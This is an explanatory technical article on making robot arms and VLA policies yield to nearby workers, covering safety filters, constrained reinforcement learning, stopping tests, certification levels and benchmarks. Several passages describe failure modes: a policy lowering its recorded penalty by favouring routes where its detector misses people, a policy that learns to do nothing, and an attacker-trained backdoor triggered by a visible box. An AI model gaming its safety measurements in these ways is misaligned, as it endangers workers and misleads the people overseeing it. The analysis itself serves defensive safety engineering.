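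In Bolla's tests with the policy π0.5, a prepared fallback was more useful than a wide choice of plans. When the planned movement was unsafe, none of 64 alternatives from the policy was safe in 43% and 44% of decisions, depending on the task set. Trying one of two short lifting motions whenever the plan looked unsafe was nearly as safe as using the full filter, falling short by 0.8 and 3.5 points.

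Choosing between plans is also hard without a perfect simulator. Neural networks that Bolla trained to predict danger recognised dangerous situations fairly well, but ranked the safety of different movements in the same situation barely better than chance. The simulator needed 5 to 8 s to compare the alternatives, but the robot had 0.25 s per decision.

A control barrier function (CBF) filter may turn out to have no solution only when the arm is already moving too fast. The shield of Thumm and Althoff avoids this problem by verifying a safe stop before the arm starts to move, so the arm can still stop safely if the shield finds no safe next step. Engineers can reduce the difference between the two methods by building the stop into the barrier function h, as Parma and colleagues do, but their recording shows that h can still become negative when the person's motion changes faster than expected.

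### Swerving into something else

A filter that steers the arm away from the worker can steer it into a post, a shelf or a second person. It protects only the parts of the robot included in its model, and only against hazards it has detected. Park and colleagues report occasional collisions of the robot's elbow and upper arm, because the filter moved the gripper clear while a separate controller positioned the other joints.

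One remedy is to include the whole arm and all nearby objects in the calculation, which requires many more sensors and permits fewer commands. Another is to limit how far the arm may leave its path. For the bench, the limit would have to be far tighter than several radians, because the fixture and the pallet are within easy reach of the arm.

Braking along the path avoids most of this problem because the arm enters only space it was already going to enter. The path still has to be clear of fixed objects. Thumm and Althoff discard any target posture that would touch the table, but this kind of check would catch a newly placed pallet only if the pallet were on the map. Stopping on the path may also leave the arm in the worker's way.

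### Leaving the policy somewhere unfamiliar

A filter can prevent collisions but leave the policy unable to finish its task. Huang and colleagues measured this on two tabletop tasks with obstacles blocking the shortest path. After training on ordinary demonstrations, π0.5 completed 30% and 45% of runs without a filter but collided in every one. With a control barrier function (CBF) filter, it never collided but completed only 5% of runs on each task. The filter kept moving the arm to positions absent from the demonstrations, where the policy's commands were unreliable.

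The effect depends on the policy. Another VLA model, GR00T N1.5, completed 40% of runs on both tasks with the same training and filter. Each figure comes from 20 runs, so even with no collisions observed, the true collision rate could be as high as about 14%.

The filter also has to intervene more often when the policy is in an unfamiliar situation. At the bench, the arm might repeatedly swing back towards the worker, and the filter would stop it each time. The filter would protect her as long as its assumptions held, but the arm would move erratically beside her and the job would not get done.

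Training can reduce the problem. Training π0.5 on demonstrations that took varied routes raised its success rate with the filter to between 65% and 90%, and *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) describes training a policy with its filter in place so that the policy learns to avoid needless overrides. The results of Römer and colleagues show that a filter that brakes along the path needs less of this training.

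But braking doesn't get the arm past a stationary obstacle. Römer and colleagues designed PACS for moving obstacles and leave static ones to future work. At the bench, the arm should therefore brake on its path for the worker's hand, which she will probably withdraw within a few seconds. If a pallet blocks the path, the arm needs a policy trained to take detours.

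## Training a policy to yield

A safety filter has less to correct if the policy already keeps clear of people. Engineers can train a policy to do this by reinforcement learning, in which it tries actions in simulation and earns rewards, or by having it imitate demonstrations. In reinforcement learning, the obvious method is to reduce the reward whenever the robot hits someone.

### Why a collision penalty is not enough

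Suppose a simulated arm earns 1 point for each part it places and loses 100 points each time it hits a simulated worker. A cautious policy places 120 parts an hour and never hits the worker. A fast policy places 150 parts an hour and hits the worker once every ten hours. The fast policy averages 150 − 10 = 140 points an hour and the cautious policy averages 120, so training favours the fast policy.

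A penalty above 300 points would reverse the result, but the penalty needed depends on how often collisions happen, which changes during training. With a penalty of 400 points, the fast policy scores 110 and loses. If it then improves to one collision with the worker every 20 hours, it scores 130 and wins again. A fixed penalty per collision therefore doesn't limit the number of collisions.

Training also gets little data on collisions because they are rare. If each policy update uses one hour of experience, about nine in ten updates include no collision, and those updates favour the fast policy.

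### Constrained reinforcement learning

Constrained reinforcement learning lets the designer set the limit directly. Each action earns a reward and may also incur a separate safety cost, such as 1 for each collision. Training then looks for the policy π that solves

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

where J_R is the average total reward per episode, J_C is the average total cost per episode and d is the limit. An episode is one attempt at the task. Many versions give less weight to rewards and costs that come later in the episode.

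The usual way to solve this problem is to combine both quantities in a Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

The multiplier λ, which cannot be negative, acts as a price for each unit of cost. Training alternates between improving the policy at the current price and adjusting the price:

new λ = max(0, λ + α(J_C − d))

The constant α sets the size of the adjustment. The price rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls while it stays below.

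*SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2025) used this method to retrain a VLA model, starting λ at 0.001 and setting α to 0.035. The limit d was about 2.32, which is 20% of the cost of 11.6 incurred by a policy trained only to succeed. If the policy's cost at the first update is 11.6, λ rises to 0.001 + 0.035 × (11.6 − 2.32) = 0.326. A shortcut that earns 1 point of reward and adds 4 units of cost is worth 0.996 points before this update and −0.30 afterwards. If the cost later falls to 1.85, each update lowers λ by about 0.016.

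The multiplier λ can overshoot. In the example of the two policies, the cautious one scores higher than the fast one only when λ is above 300. With a strict limit, λ would climb past 300 and the collisions would stop, but it would then drift back below 300 and they would return. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) describes such oscillations and damps them by making λ respond to the current excess over the limit and its rate of change, as well as to the accumulated excess. *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) replaces the running sum of the excess with a weighted average, because the sum can grow very quickly if the limit is tight and the first policy is unsafe.

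### What an average allows

A robot that runs 500 episodes a day can commit five violations a day and still meet a limit of 0.01 violations per episode. Because the limit applies to an average, the robot can also meet it while protecting the worker poorly whenever the worker crouches. A conformal margin has the same weakness.

The multiplier only affects training. Once the robot is in use, nothing in the policy measures the cost or enforces the limit. *VLSA* (2025) criticises SafeVLA for this, arguing that reinforcement learning treats safety as a soft objective and leaves the robot's behaviour dependent on the network's outputs.

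Risk-sensitive methods limit the penalty in the worst episodes instead of the average over all episodes. Suppose that, over 100 episodes, one policy receives a penalty of 1 in ten episodes and another receives a penalty of 10 in a single episode. Both average 0.1. Over their worst five episodes, the first policy averages 1 and the second averages 2, so a limit of 1.5 on this average would reject only the second. This is useful near people if the penalty reflects severity, because one violent blow can be much worse than ten light touches. But the estimate comes from training episodes, so it cannot account for a kind of accident that never occurred in them.

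### SafeVLA in simulated homes

Zhang and colleagues trained a simulated household robot on three tasks: finding an object, picking one up, and doing both in turn. They started from a policy learned from demonstrations and used 150,000 computer-generated indoor scenes. They penalized the robot for colliding or getting stuck in a tight corner, hitting an object it had seen earlier but could no longer see, damaging fragile items near its target, knocking down something precariously balanced, or touching dangerous equipment such as a lit stove.

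| Training method | Find: success, cost | Pick up: success, cost | Find and pick up: success, cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for success only | 82.2%, 12.4 | 91.2%, 7.1 | 60.5%, 43.4 |
| Reward minus safety costs | 75.0%, 4.8 | 91.8%, 7.5 | 45.0%, 18.2 |
| Constrained reinforcement learning | 86.5%, 1.9 | 92.8%, 0.4 | 63.7%, 8.1 |

Constrained training reduced the total cost by 84% compared with training for success alone, and success rose slightly on every task. Subtracting the costs from the reward was less effective, because it made the robot safer on two tasks but less successful at them, and it did not reduce the cost of picking things up. Zhang and colleagues also tried several fixed penalties, and none achieved as much success within the cost limit.

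The limit of 2.32 did not hold in unfamiliar conditions. When the researchers changed the colours, lighting or materials in the scenes, the cost of the finding task rose from 1.85 to between 2.5 and 3.2. In the ordinary tests, no episode had a cost above 10, but with new colours the average cost of finding and picking up an object was 15.3.

None of the five costs concerns people. The closest one penalizes hitting something that is out of view, as the worker would be when she steps behind the pallet. Training reduced this cost from 3.7 to 1.1 per episode, but it then made up about 60% of the total remaining cost. The violation most relevant to the bench was therefore among the hardest to remove.

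The choice of scenes mattered as much as the training method. When Zhang and colleagues trained in simple one-room scenes without the special hazards, the cost on the finding task rose from 1.9 to 5.0, slightly worse than with the penalty method. A policy for the bench would probably need to train with people who crouch, reach over the pallet and turn round suddenly. The group also ran a trained policy on a real two-armed robot but reported no collision rates for it.

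### Training for the worst moment

Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, object that a price on average cost makes the policy trade safety against reward everywhere, even where there is no danger. Their method trains a second network, the safety critic, to estimate

V(s) = max over policies of (min over time of ℓ)

where s is the current situation and ℓ is a safety margin that is negative during a violation. V is the worst margin the robot will reach if it acts as safely as it can from now on. (The full version gives less weight to distant moments.) If the margins along a path are 0.60, 0.45, −0.05 and 0.50 m, their average is a comfortable 0.375 m, but the worst is −0.05 m, so the path is unsafe.

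Training optimizes only the task reward where the critic predicts that the policy's action leaves a safe way to continue, and only safety elsewhere. To test whether this separation helps, Tayal and Nambi compared it with using the same critic as an ordinary penalty. In a simulated navigation task, the robot trained with the penalty reached its goal without a violation in 33% of episodes, compared with 54% for the full method, and its cost was higher.

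ShieldVLA had a lower safety cost than SafeVLA in all five simulated settings. Tayal and Nambi report an average reduction of 57%, although averaging the five published reductions gives about 48%. A simulated Franka arm reaching past a cylinder succeeded without a violation in only 45% of attempts, up from 34% with SafeVLA. None of the tests involved people. The critic's estimates can also be wrong, and how strongly training pushes the policy towards safety still depends on an average cost.

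Both methods need experience of unsafe situations, but it would be unethical to collect it by letting a robot hit workers. *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* identifies the scarcity of failure and near-miss data as one reason why safety lags behind other abilities in VLA models. *SafeDojo* (2026) describes one alternative: a model trained on video predicts how unsafe possible actions would be, and the policy trains on those predictions. The predictions will be unreliable if the video model does not accurately represent what happens when a robot meets a person.

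### Leaning on the filter

Engineers can also train a policy with its safety filter switched on, so that exploration causes fewer accidents. But the policy may then depend on the filter. Suppose the worker keeps her hand in the tray for 3 s. The arm can wait at a distance or drive at her until the filter stops it. It loses about 3 s either way, so the reward does not favor waiting. But driving at her causes more hard braking beside her and is dangerous if the filter fails.

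*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) gives a bound on this danger. Over a given number of steps, the chance of a violation without the filter is at most the chance of a violation with it plus the chance that the policy would trigger the filter. A policy that rarely triggers a reliable filter is therefore fairly safe without it.

Penalizing the policy for triggering the filter seems the natural remedy, but the size of the penalty is hard to choose. Suppose the arm earns 1 point per part and, while the worker is beside it, triggers the filter once for every two parts. With a penalty of 0.1, it still earns 0.95 points per part and has only a small incentive to trigger the filter less. With a penalty of 3, it loses half a point per part, so it scores higher by standing still.

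Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023), in *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found the same difficulty with a simulated mobile robot that had to reach a button among moving obstacles. A penalty of 0.01 did not change how often the shield intervened. With a penalty of 0.1, the policy put avoiding the shield above everything else and performed far worse at the task.

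They proposed two ways to avoid the penalty. Both check whether the policy's whole intended movement, followed by a stop, would avoid everywhere the person could be. If the check fails, "proactive replacement" tries random alternatives until one passes, while "proactive projection" shortens or redirects the movement to a nearby clear point. If neither finds a safe movement, the robot takes a neutral action, such as staying in place.

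On a simulated arm working near a person, the shield originally intervened in 2.5% of steps. Replacement and projection each reduced this to about 0.25%. Replacement did not affect task performance, and projection reduced it only slightly. Constrained reinforcement learning, with each intervention counting as 1 toward the constrained total, never produced a policy that both worked well and triggered the shield less, even after extensive tuning. Thumm and colleagues attribute this to the task's complexity. The method had worked better in simpler settings, where it reduced the number of wrong buttons the mobile robot pressed.

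It is unclear how much the arm's policy itself learned about yielding. Another component replaced its unsafe choices, so the drop in the intervention rate from 2.5% to 0.25% doesn't show what the policy would do alone. Even the lower rate amounts to one intervention in a full episode of 400 steps, which is too many for the bound to offer real assurance. The policy's inputs included the distance from the gripper to the person's head but not to the hands, so it could have learned to keep away from someone leaning in, but it had no direct way to detect a hand in the tray.

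Tayal and Nambi later separated reward from safety, which makes the training signal more selective. This approach seems more promising than looking for a single penalty that suits every situation.

### Learning when people slow the robot down

A robot can also yield by working somewhere else. In scheduling experiments, Faroni and colleagues used records of past slowdowns to train a network to estimate how much the safety system would slow the arm, given the positions and current goals of the arm and the operator. The network needed neither the safety rules nor a prediction of the operator's path.

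In one test, a UR5e arm placed small boxes into any of four larger ones while an operator packed, inspected and refilled items nearby. After about 90 minutes of data collection, the network could predict the arm's average speed over the next 14 s for each possible destination. The arm then chose the destination with the highest predicted speed.

| How the arm chose a box | Average time per task | Average speed, as a share of normal |
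|---|---|---|
| In fixed order | 26.8 s | 55% |
| At random | 24.7 s | 60% |
| Farthest from the operator's current position | 24.5 s | 60% |
| Highest predicted speed | 18.6 s | 74% |

Choosing the box farthest from the operator was hardly better than choosing at random, because the operator moved often and might soon be beside it. The prediction helped because it accounted for where the operator was heading. Each method had only one run of about 25 minutes, and the operator pressed a button at the start of each new operation to tell the robot what came next. The predictive method also depends on people working in a fairly repeatable way.

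The network has to relearn if someone changes the safety settings. In simulation, a network trained with slowdown distances 20% larger than the real ones made each task 9% longer. A companion study, Faroni, Spanò and colleagues (2025), in *On Using Neural Networks to Learn Safety Speed Reduction in Human-Robot Collaboration*, measured the effect of inaccurate tracking. With perfect knowledge of the person's position, the better of two networks had a typical error of about 1.6% of full speed. With 5 cm of random position error, that rose to about 3.9%. (The text names the other network as the better one, but the published errors point the other way.)

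Like a bad forecast, these errors only waste time, so scheduling is a low-risk place to use learning. At the bench, the arm could work on the far fixture while the worker sorts parts in the tray, and the shield would rarely have to intervene.

### Stopping partway through a task

People often arrive after a robot has begun a task, so a policy must be able to stop partway through. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability in policies retrained not to perform a prohibited task, using LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks. In each test, the original policy began the task and the retrained policy took over, either soon after the gripper first closed or about halfway between that point and completion.

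The paper's own method, State-Aware Fallback Imitation (SAFI), replaces the action at every stage in demonstrations of the prohibited task with a command to keep the arm still and the gripper as it is. The policy learns to imitate these holding actions while also training on the original actions for its other tasks.

| Policy | Completed prohibited task from the start | Completed it after takeover | Drops and other incidents after takeover | Success on other tasks |
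|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.1% | 99.7% | 12.1% | 95.9% |
| Trained to avoid the demonstrated actions (NPO-RT) | 1.5% | 31.9% | 19.9% | 95.9% |
| Trained to return to its starting posture (Refusal FT) | 0.2% | 11.6% | 4.1% | 87.8% |
| Trained to hold (SAFI) | 0% | 1.3% | 0% | 94.6% |

Testing only from the start of the task would have made all three retrained policies look safe. The policy trained to return to its starting posture never turned on the stove when it ran from the start, but it did so in 97.5% of trials when it took over early in the task and in all trials when it took over later. Its training examples had stopped before the robot touched the stove's knob. In another task, it usually didn't place the bottle, but 65% of the later takeovers led to an incident such as dropping it.

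Liu and colleagues confirmed that the training examples had to cover later stages of the task. A policy taught to hold only before the gripper first closed still refused the task from the start, but finished it in about 99% of takeovers. When they spread the same number of examples across the whole task, the policy finished it in only 0.6% of takeovers.

The robot still completed some tasks when it should have held still. Most of these completions came from one task, in which it carried a bowl to a plate. It finished that task in 27.5% of the later takeovers, and in about 37% when the researchers watched for twice as long. It probably drifted slowly instead of staying still. At a real bench, a drift of a few centimetres could matter if someone's fingers were under the gripper.

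The trigger in these tests was a prohibited instruction, but at the bench it would be a person. Another experiment is closer to this because its trigger was visual. An attacker had trained a policy to move a particular box to a chosen place whenever the box appeared, and SAFI retrained it to hold instead. The instruction could be the same with or without the box, so the policy had to respond to visual input. The retrained policy held properly in 87.5% of takeovers, never completed the attack, and still succeeded at 96% of ordinary tasks.

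A worker half hidden by a pallet is much harder to recognise than a box that always looks the same, but recognition may not be the only obstacle. *Act on What You See* reports that VLA models for navigation already distinguish pedestrians from objects internally and carry signs of future collisions, but that imitation does not teach them to use this information to move suitably. The paper describes retraining the models on pairs of scenes in which a person replaced an object. Similar training might teach a robot arm to hold still when it sees a hand but continue when it sees an empty glove.

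Liu and colleagues worked only in simulation, with one type of VLA model and one training run for each policy. They chose only tasks in which a simple scripted hold prevented completion and caused no incident. A humanoid in mid-step or an arm pressing on someone's hand would need a different fallback. The method also doesn't teach a policy when to start again after stopping, which a robot beside people has to do many times a day.

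### When doing nothing scores well

A robot that never moves satisfies any limit on violations because it commits almost none. Training prevents the robot from learning to stay still only if the reward for working is large enough. When Liu and colleagues trained a policy to hold without also training it on the other tasks, it stopped almost every prohibited task, but its success on the permitted ones fell to zero.

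Crude safety signals can have a similar effect. Tayal and Nambi replaced their graded safety margin with a signal that only recorded whether a collision had occurred. The Franka arm's cost fell from 3.5 to 1.2, but its success rate also fell, from 45% to 25%. They explain that the policy learned to avoid large safe areas because the signal didn't indicate how close a collision was. In a task that involved fetching objects, however, the crude signal raised the success rate from 49% to 60%, but also raised the cost.

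Sometimes a robot should stop trying. Zhang and colleagues gave their robot tasks that it could almost never complete. The policy trained only for success kept trying and had an average cost of 71.7, while the constrained policy usually explored cautiously for a while and then stopped, with a cost of 2.2. At the bench, an arm should give up when the worker won't move her hand, but it should start moving again once she has left.

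An overall success rate can't distinguish these cases. A better test would require the arm to move at close to its normal speed when nobody is in the room, and apply the safety limit when people are present. This would penalize needless waiting without rewarding the policy for rushing past someone.

### When missing a person pays

A second problem arises if the robot's own detector is used to determine when a violation has occurred. Suppose the arm can reach the fixture from the left, where its camera detects the worker 99% of the time, or from the right, where the pallet hides her and the detection rate is only 60%. The arm comes too close to her in 5% of passes from either side.

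| Route | True violations per pass | Violations the detector records |
|---|---|---|
| Left, clear view | 0.05 | 0.0495 |
| Right, partly hidden | 0.05 | 0.030 |

With a limit of 0.04, the left route fails and the right one passes. Training would therefore steer the arm towards the side where it is least able to detect her. This requires no intention to deceive, because the recorded cost is lower there. A humanoid with a camera in its head could lower its recorded cost in the same way by facing away from people.

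None of these studies tested for this problem, but some of their designs seem vulnerable to it. Faroni and colleagues' network favours places where the safety system has not slowed the arm. If a pallet hid the operator from that system near one of the boxes, the arm would move there at full speed, and the network would learn that this box was a fast choice whenever the operator worked beside it. The penalty for triggering a shield has the same weakness, because a shield does not intervene when it fails to detect a person.

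Tayal and Nambi's safety scores come from a vision-language model that rates camera images. One of its five questions for navigation is how much of the relevant obstacle is hidden, which should increase the penalty for approaching a half-hidden person. But that question is worth only 2 of the 19 points, and it can't help if no part of the person is visible. They also adjust the scores using a separate record of whether anything unsafe happened in each episode, which gives some protection if that record comes from another source.

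The best remedy is to calculate the penalty from information that the policy cannot influence. A simulator records the position of every simulated person, even one behind a pallet. In a real cell, extra cameras or a motion-capture system could provide these positions during training. The penalty could also cover fast movement near any space that the robot has not recently checked, so that losing sight of someone never improves the score. This addition matters most when a robot keeps learning from its daily work, because the simulator's perfect record is then no longer available.

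### People who never react

Many simulated people follow a recording and do not react to the robot. Thumm and colleagues varied where their recorded person started, but the person's movements did not depend on what the arm did. Faroni and colleagues' planner also treats the operator as unaffected by the robot.

One advantage of training beside simulated people who never make way is that the policy cannot learn to rely on people moving. If simulated people always stepped back when the arm came within 0.5 m, a policy that kept going would save time and never hit anyone. It might then also keep going toward a real worker whose back is turned.

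Simulated people replayed from recordings sometimes do things that real people would avoid, such as walking into an arm that has already stopped. If training counts these contacts as violations, it penalizes the policy for events that were hard to prevent, and the policy may learn to stay far away or do nothing. Recordings also repeat the same timing. If a simulated hand always leaves the tray after 2 s, the policy may learn to start moving after 2 s instead of checking that the hand has gone.

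Real workers also adapt to a robot. Someone who finds that the arm always stops for her may begin to reach in earlier, so the policy will be used in situations that were rare in training. Recordings of people working beside a stationary robot, or with no robot, do not show this adaptation.

A more realistic simulation would mix people who make way, people who ignore the arm and people who change direction at the last moment. The limit should then apply to each group separately, because a good overall average could hide frequent violations against the few who ignore the arm.

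## Testing and certifying that the robot will yield

A robot arm that yielded to every simulated worker in training may still fail to yield to a real one. Before workers rely on it to yield, someone must produce evidence that it will. This evidence can come from a mathematical proof, tests on the robot, or records of the robot at work.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
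| Proof under assumptions | The robot stops in time for every movement that fits the assumptions, including movements nobody tried | Whether the assumptions hold at this bench |
| Statistical testing | How often the whole robot fails in conditions like those of the test | Conditions the test left out, and failures too rare to appear in it |
| Monitoring in use | How the robot behaves around real workers, and whether it is getting worse | Whether it was safe to start, and any failure the monitor doesn't record |

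A proof can greatly reduce the testing needed. The proof behind Thumm and Althoff's shield covers every command the policy could output, so testers only need to check the proof's assumptions instead of trying each command.

### Measuring what a proof assumes

| Assumption | How to check it on the real robot | What can make it false later |
|---|---|---|
| The arm stops within a stated distance | Brake from full speed with the heaviest part and the arm fully extended | Worn brakes or a heavier part |
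| The system reacts within a stated time | Trigger it at random moments while the computer is busy, and time the response | A larger network or more software on the same computer |
| The arm follows its planned path | Film the arm from outside during hard braking | A load that bends or swings |
| The tracker's error stays within its margin | Compare its output with motion capture for each posture, uniform and light level | New clothing or a moved lamp |
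| The sensors detect everyone in range | Stage entries from every side and count the misses | A pallet in front of the camera |
| People move no faster than a stated speed | Record workers doing the job and measure their hands and feet | A faster job or a part that falls |

A few measurements rarely include the worst case. Pilz describes taking the highest of ten response times, but that value has only a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of exceeding the 95th percentile, the time that 95% of responses stay below. A 95% chance requires 59 measurements, or about 3,000 for the 99.9th percentile. Even 3,000 measurements would probably miss a delay that occurs once a week.

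Enforcing an assumption is often easier than measuring it. At the bench, a simple timer could stop the arm whenever the latest available position is at least 0.15 s old. The proof would then depend on the timer and the brakes rather than on the neural network's longest run time. No such device can limit how fast the worker moves her hand, so the recordings of people matter more than their place at the bottom of the table suggests.

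Testers also have to check that the robot's software matches the mathematics. *LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a control barrier filter that steered a real arm around a fragile bottle. The filter includes a slack term that lets it break the distance rule, with a penalty, so that it can always find a command. The rule is guaranteed only while the slack is zero, so a test of such a filter should log the slack in every cycle.

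### What a performance level promises

In the ISO 13849 grades, a dangerous failure is one that would stop a safety function from acting when somebody needs it. A scanner that stops working while the room is empty has failed dangerously even though nobody is hurt. The last column shows how long a function would have to run without such a failure to demonstrate the level by testing alone.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Roughly one in | Failure-free hours needed |
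|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 hours | 30,000 |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 to 330,000 hours | 300,000 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 330,000 to 1 million hours | 1 million |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 1 to 10 million hours | 3 million |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10 to 100 million hours | 30 million |

According to IBF Solutions, the 2011 edition of ISO 10218 required all safety functions to meet level d and to use an architecture called category 3, in which no single fault may disable the function. The 2025 edition instead lists a default level for each function, and a designer can depart from it only after a fuller risk assessment with more paperwork. This changes little for a yielding arm, because the protective stop and the reduced-speed limit both default to level d.

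To show that a device meets level d, manufacturers calculate its failure rate from the known failure rates of its parts, the number of independent channels, the share of faults that self-tests catch, and the chance that one cause disables both channels. A laser scanner can therefore qualify long before anyone has run it for 3 million hours.

The hourly figure accounts for parts that break but not for mistakes in the design or software. The standard's rules on how engineers specify, write and check the system are meant to prevent those mistakes. Neither method works well for a neural network that misses a crouching worker, because no part has broken and there may be no faulty line of code for an inspector to find.

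### Counting hours without a failure

If a function fails at a constant rate of r per hour, the chance of seeing no failure in n hours is e^(−rn). Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate still reasonably consistent with a clean record:

r = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n

To show with 95% confidence that a robot has fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, testers need 3 million hours of operation without one. Running around the clock, one robot would take 342 years to reach that total, and 500 robots would take 250 days. A single dangerous failure during the test raises the requirement to about 4.7 million hours.

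The 65,000 hours that Claims Journal reports for Digit fall far short of this. If no dangerous failure occurred in those hours, which the total does not establish, the bound would be 3/65,000, or about 5 in 100,000 per hour. That would be enough for level a, but it is 46 times the limit for level d. It would also be weak evidence of how well the robots yield to people, because they worked behind barriers.

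Updating the detector makes it harder to accumulate enough hours. If the owner of the 500 robots retrains their detector every month, each version collects 360,000 hours before it is replaced, which is enough for level b at most. Hours from earlier versions still provide some evidence if the change was small, but nobody has a reliable way to say how much, because retraining can alter a network's response to scenes the engineers didn't mean to affect.

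Counting encounters is more sensible than counting hours, because an hour in an empty room doesn't test whether the robot yields. If the worker comes within range 50 times in an eight-hour shift and every missed encounter counts as a dangerous failure, level d allows about one miss in 6 million encounters. Showing that takes about 19 million encounters without a miss, which would take 36 years on a test rig that stages one every minute.

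Using two sensors keeps the number of test entries manageable. Suppose the arm fails to stop only if a camera and a laser scanner both miss the worker. If the camera misses one entry in 1,000, the scanner misses one in 10,000, and the misses are unrelated, both will miss one entry in 10 million, which is good enough. About 3,000 entries without a miss would support the camera's figure, and about 30,000 would support the scanner's.

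The result depends on the camera's and scanner's misses being unrelated. If one in 50 of the camera's misses has a cause that also makes the scanner miss, such as a worker lying on the floor below the laser beam, the two miss together once in 50,000 entries, which is 125 times too often. The most useful test of the scanner is therefore to repeat the entries that the camera missed.

### Tests aimed at yielding

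Tests alone cannot establish level d, but they can find common faults quickly. If a robot has no failures in 300 trials, its failure rate in those conditions is probably below 1%. A robot should pass 300 trials with a dummy hand before it is allowed near a person's hand.

To test how the robot responds to people who arrive mid-task, the tester should send in a dummy hand at random moments, including while the gripper is closing, while a part is halfway into the fixture and while the arm is already braking. Liu and colleagues' takeover tests showed how much the starting point matters. A powered rail can move the hand at 1.6 and 2.0 m/s without risk to anyone. The tester should record the closest distance, the arm's speed when contact first became possible, and the force of any contact. Recording only "no collision" would not distinguish a stop 1 cm from the hand from one 50 cm away.

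A test for hidden people can have a dummy step out from behind a pallet that is in a different place each time. In some runs, the dummy should already be behind the pallet when the robot starts up.

Unusual postures include kneeling, lying down, reaching over the pallet, carrying a box that hides the chest, and standing so close to a colleague that the two look like one person. The results for each posture need to stay separate. If ten postures each have 300 trials without a failure, the results support an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate for each posture. Pooling the trials would give 0.1%, but that figure applies only if workers adopt the ten postures equally often.

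A dummy may be easier or harder to detect than a person. Testers can check this by having people hold the same postures at a safe distance and comparing how often the detector finds the people and the dummy.

Testers can easily simulate sensor loss by covering a lens or unplugging a cable. They should also freeze the camera image, which is harder for the robot to detect because the picture looks normal and can still show an empty bench after someone has arrived. Other tests should delay the sensor data, dim the lights and smear the lens. A robot passes if it reaches a safe state within the time its safety calculation allows. A humanoid should also be tested with these faults in mid-step.

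**Empty rooms.** Some runs should involve nobody at all, to catch a robot that passes the other tests by barely moving.

After each update, the tester should repeat the whole set and add new cases. If engineers keep correcting the policy until it passes the same 300 trials, the trials gradually become training data, and passing them is weaker evidence each time. The site matters as much as the software, because a robot tested among low tables may behave differently among tall shelves. Part 2 of R15.08, the US standard for industrial mobile robots, now requires organisations that deploy warehouse robots to assess the risks at their own site before installation, according to EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never Be Responsible for Warehouse Safety*.

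### What LIBERO-Safety measures

The largest public test of this kind for VLA models, built by Cui and colleagues, runs in simulation. Its 75 tasks fall into five groups: grasping objects by a safe part, working alongside a stand-in for a person, avoiding clutter on a table, avoiding a hand that holds an object, and refusing dangerous instructions. Each group has three levels of difficulty. The software can vary the layout, lighting, camera angle and starting posture, and can add fog or blur to the image.

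People appear mostly as hands. The group combined a standard computer model of the human hand with software that generates realistic grips to produce 462 pairs of hands and objects. In the tasks with moving obstacles, an obstacle can move back and forth along a line or around a circle, regardless of what the robot does.

The researchers trained eight models on 19,664 demonstrations in which a motion planner had avoided every collision. An episode ended in failure if any forbidden contact occurred or the gripper force exceeded a set threshold. These are the success rates of four of the models at avoiding a hand holding an object.

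| Model | Stationary hand | Moving hand | Unfamiliar hand pose or object |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 55.3% | 58.7% | 51.3% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 50.7% | 54.7% | 50.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 61.3% | 50.7% | 42.7% |
| OpenVLA | 0% | 20.7% | 0% |

With unfamiliar hands, π0.5 succeeded in 51.3% of episodes and collided with the hand in 10.0%. The remaining 39% or so failed without a collision. Cui and colleagues describe failures in which robots stopped out of excessive caution, swung back and forth until time ran out, or picked up the wrong object. An arm that stopped in front of the hand and waited for it to leave would have yielded correctly, but it would have received the same score as one that fetched the wrong bowl.

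A motion planner with perfect knowledge of the scene completed 87% of the same tasks without a collision, so most of them had a safe solution. Training on avoidance helped. In a separate comparison, π0.5 collided in 60.3% of episodes after training on demonstrations without obstacles, and in 75.7% with no training on the tasks.

The effect of more data is less certain. Raising demonstrations per task from 50 to 500 reduced π0.5's collision rate with unfamiliar hands from 12.7% to 10.0%, a difference of about four collisions in 150 episodes (five tasks × ten trials × three training runs). OpenVLA-OFT's rate fell more, from 20.0% to 11.7%.

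The benchmark has large gaps as a test of yielding. It counts a light touch on the hand and a hard blow as the same violation, and it doesn't check whether the arm kept enough distance to stop. None of its levels includes a hidden person who later steps out. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot reproduce hardware delays or unpredictable human behaviour. It is still a reasonable way to reject bad policies early. For example, a 10% collision rate around hands that move slowly and regularly is a good reason to reject a policy that has no safety filter.

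### Watching the robot at work

Monitoring the robot in use can reveal situations no tester thought of, such as a new delivery route that brings people past the arm from behind. But a record of stops and collisions omits the worst errors. If the detector misses a worker while the arm happens to be elsewhere, there is no stop or collision to record, and the log shows an empty room. Counting misses requires a second sensor, or people who review footage from times when the detector reported nobody.

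Data from a fleet reveals a change in a detector's miss rate much sooner than data from a single robot. Suppose a new uniform doubles the miss rate from one entry in 1,000 to two. With 50 entries per shift, one robot would go from one miss every 20 shifts to one every 10, and it could take a year or more to be sure that anything had changed. A hundred robots would go from 5 misses per shift to 10, and the difference would be obvious within a week.

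Agility Robotics treats monitoring as one of two principles for AI in safety functions. It wants manufacturers to measure how well a model performs and why it fails, then watch deployed robots for poor performance, unforeseen conditions and model drift (a gradual loss of accuracy as conditions diverge from the training data). This is sensible, but Agility's article sets no threshold at which a robot would have to leave service. Without one, a monitor could record a decline for months while the robot keeps working.

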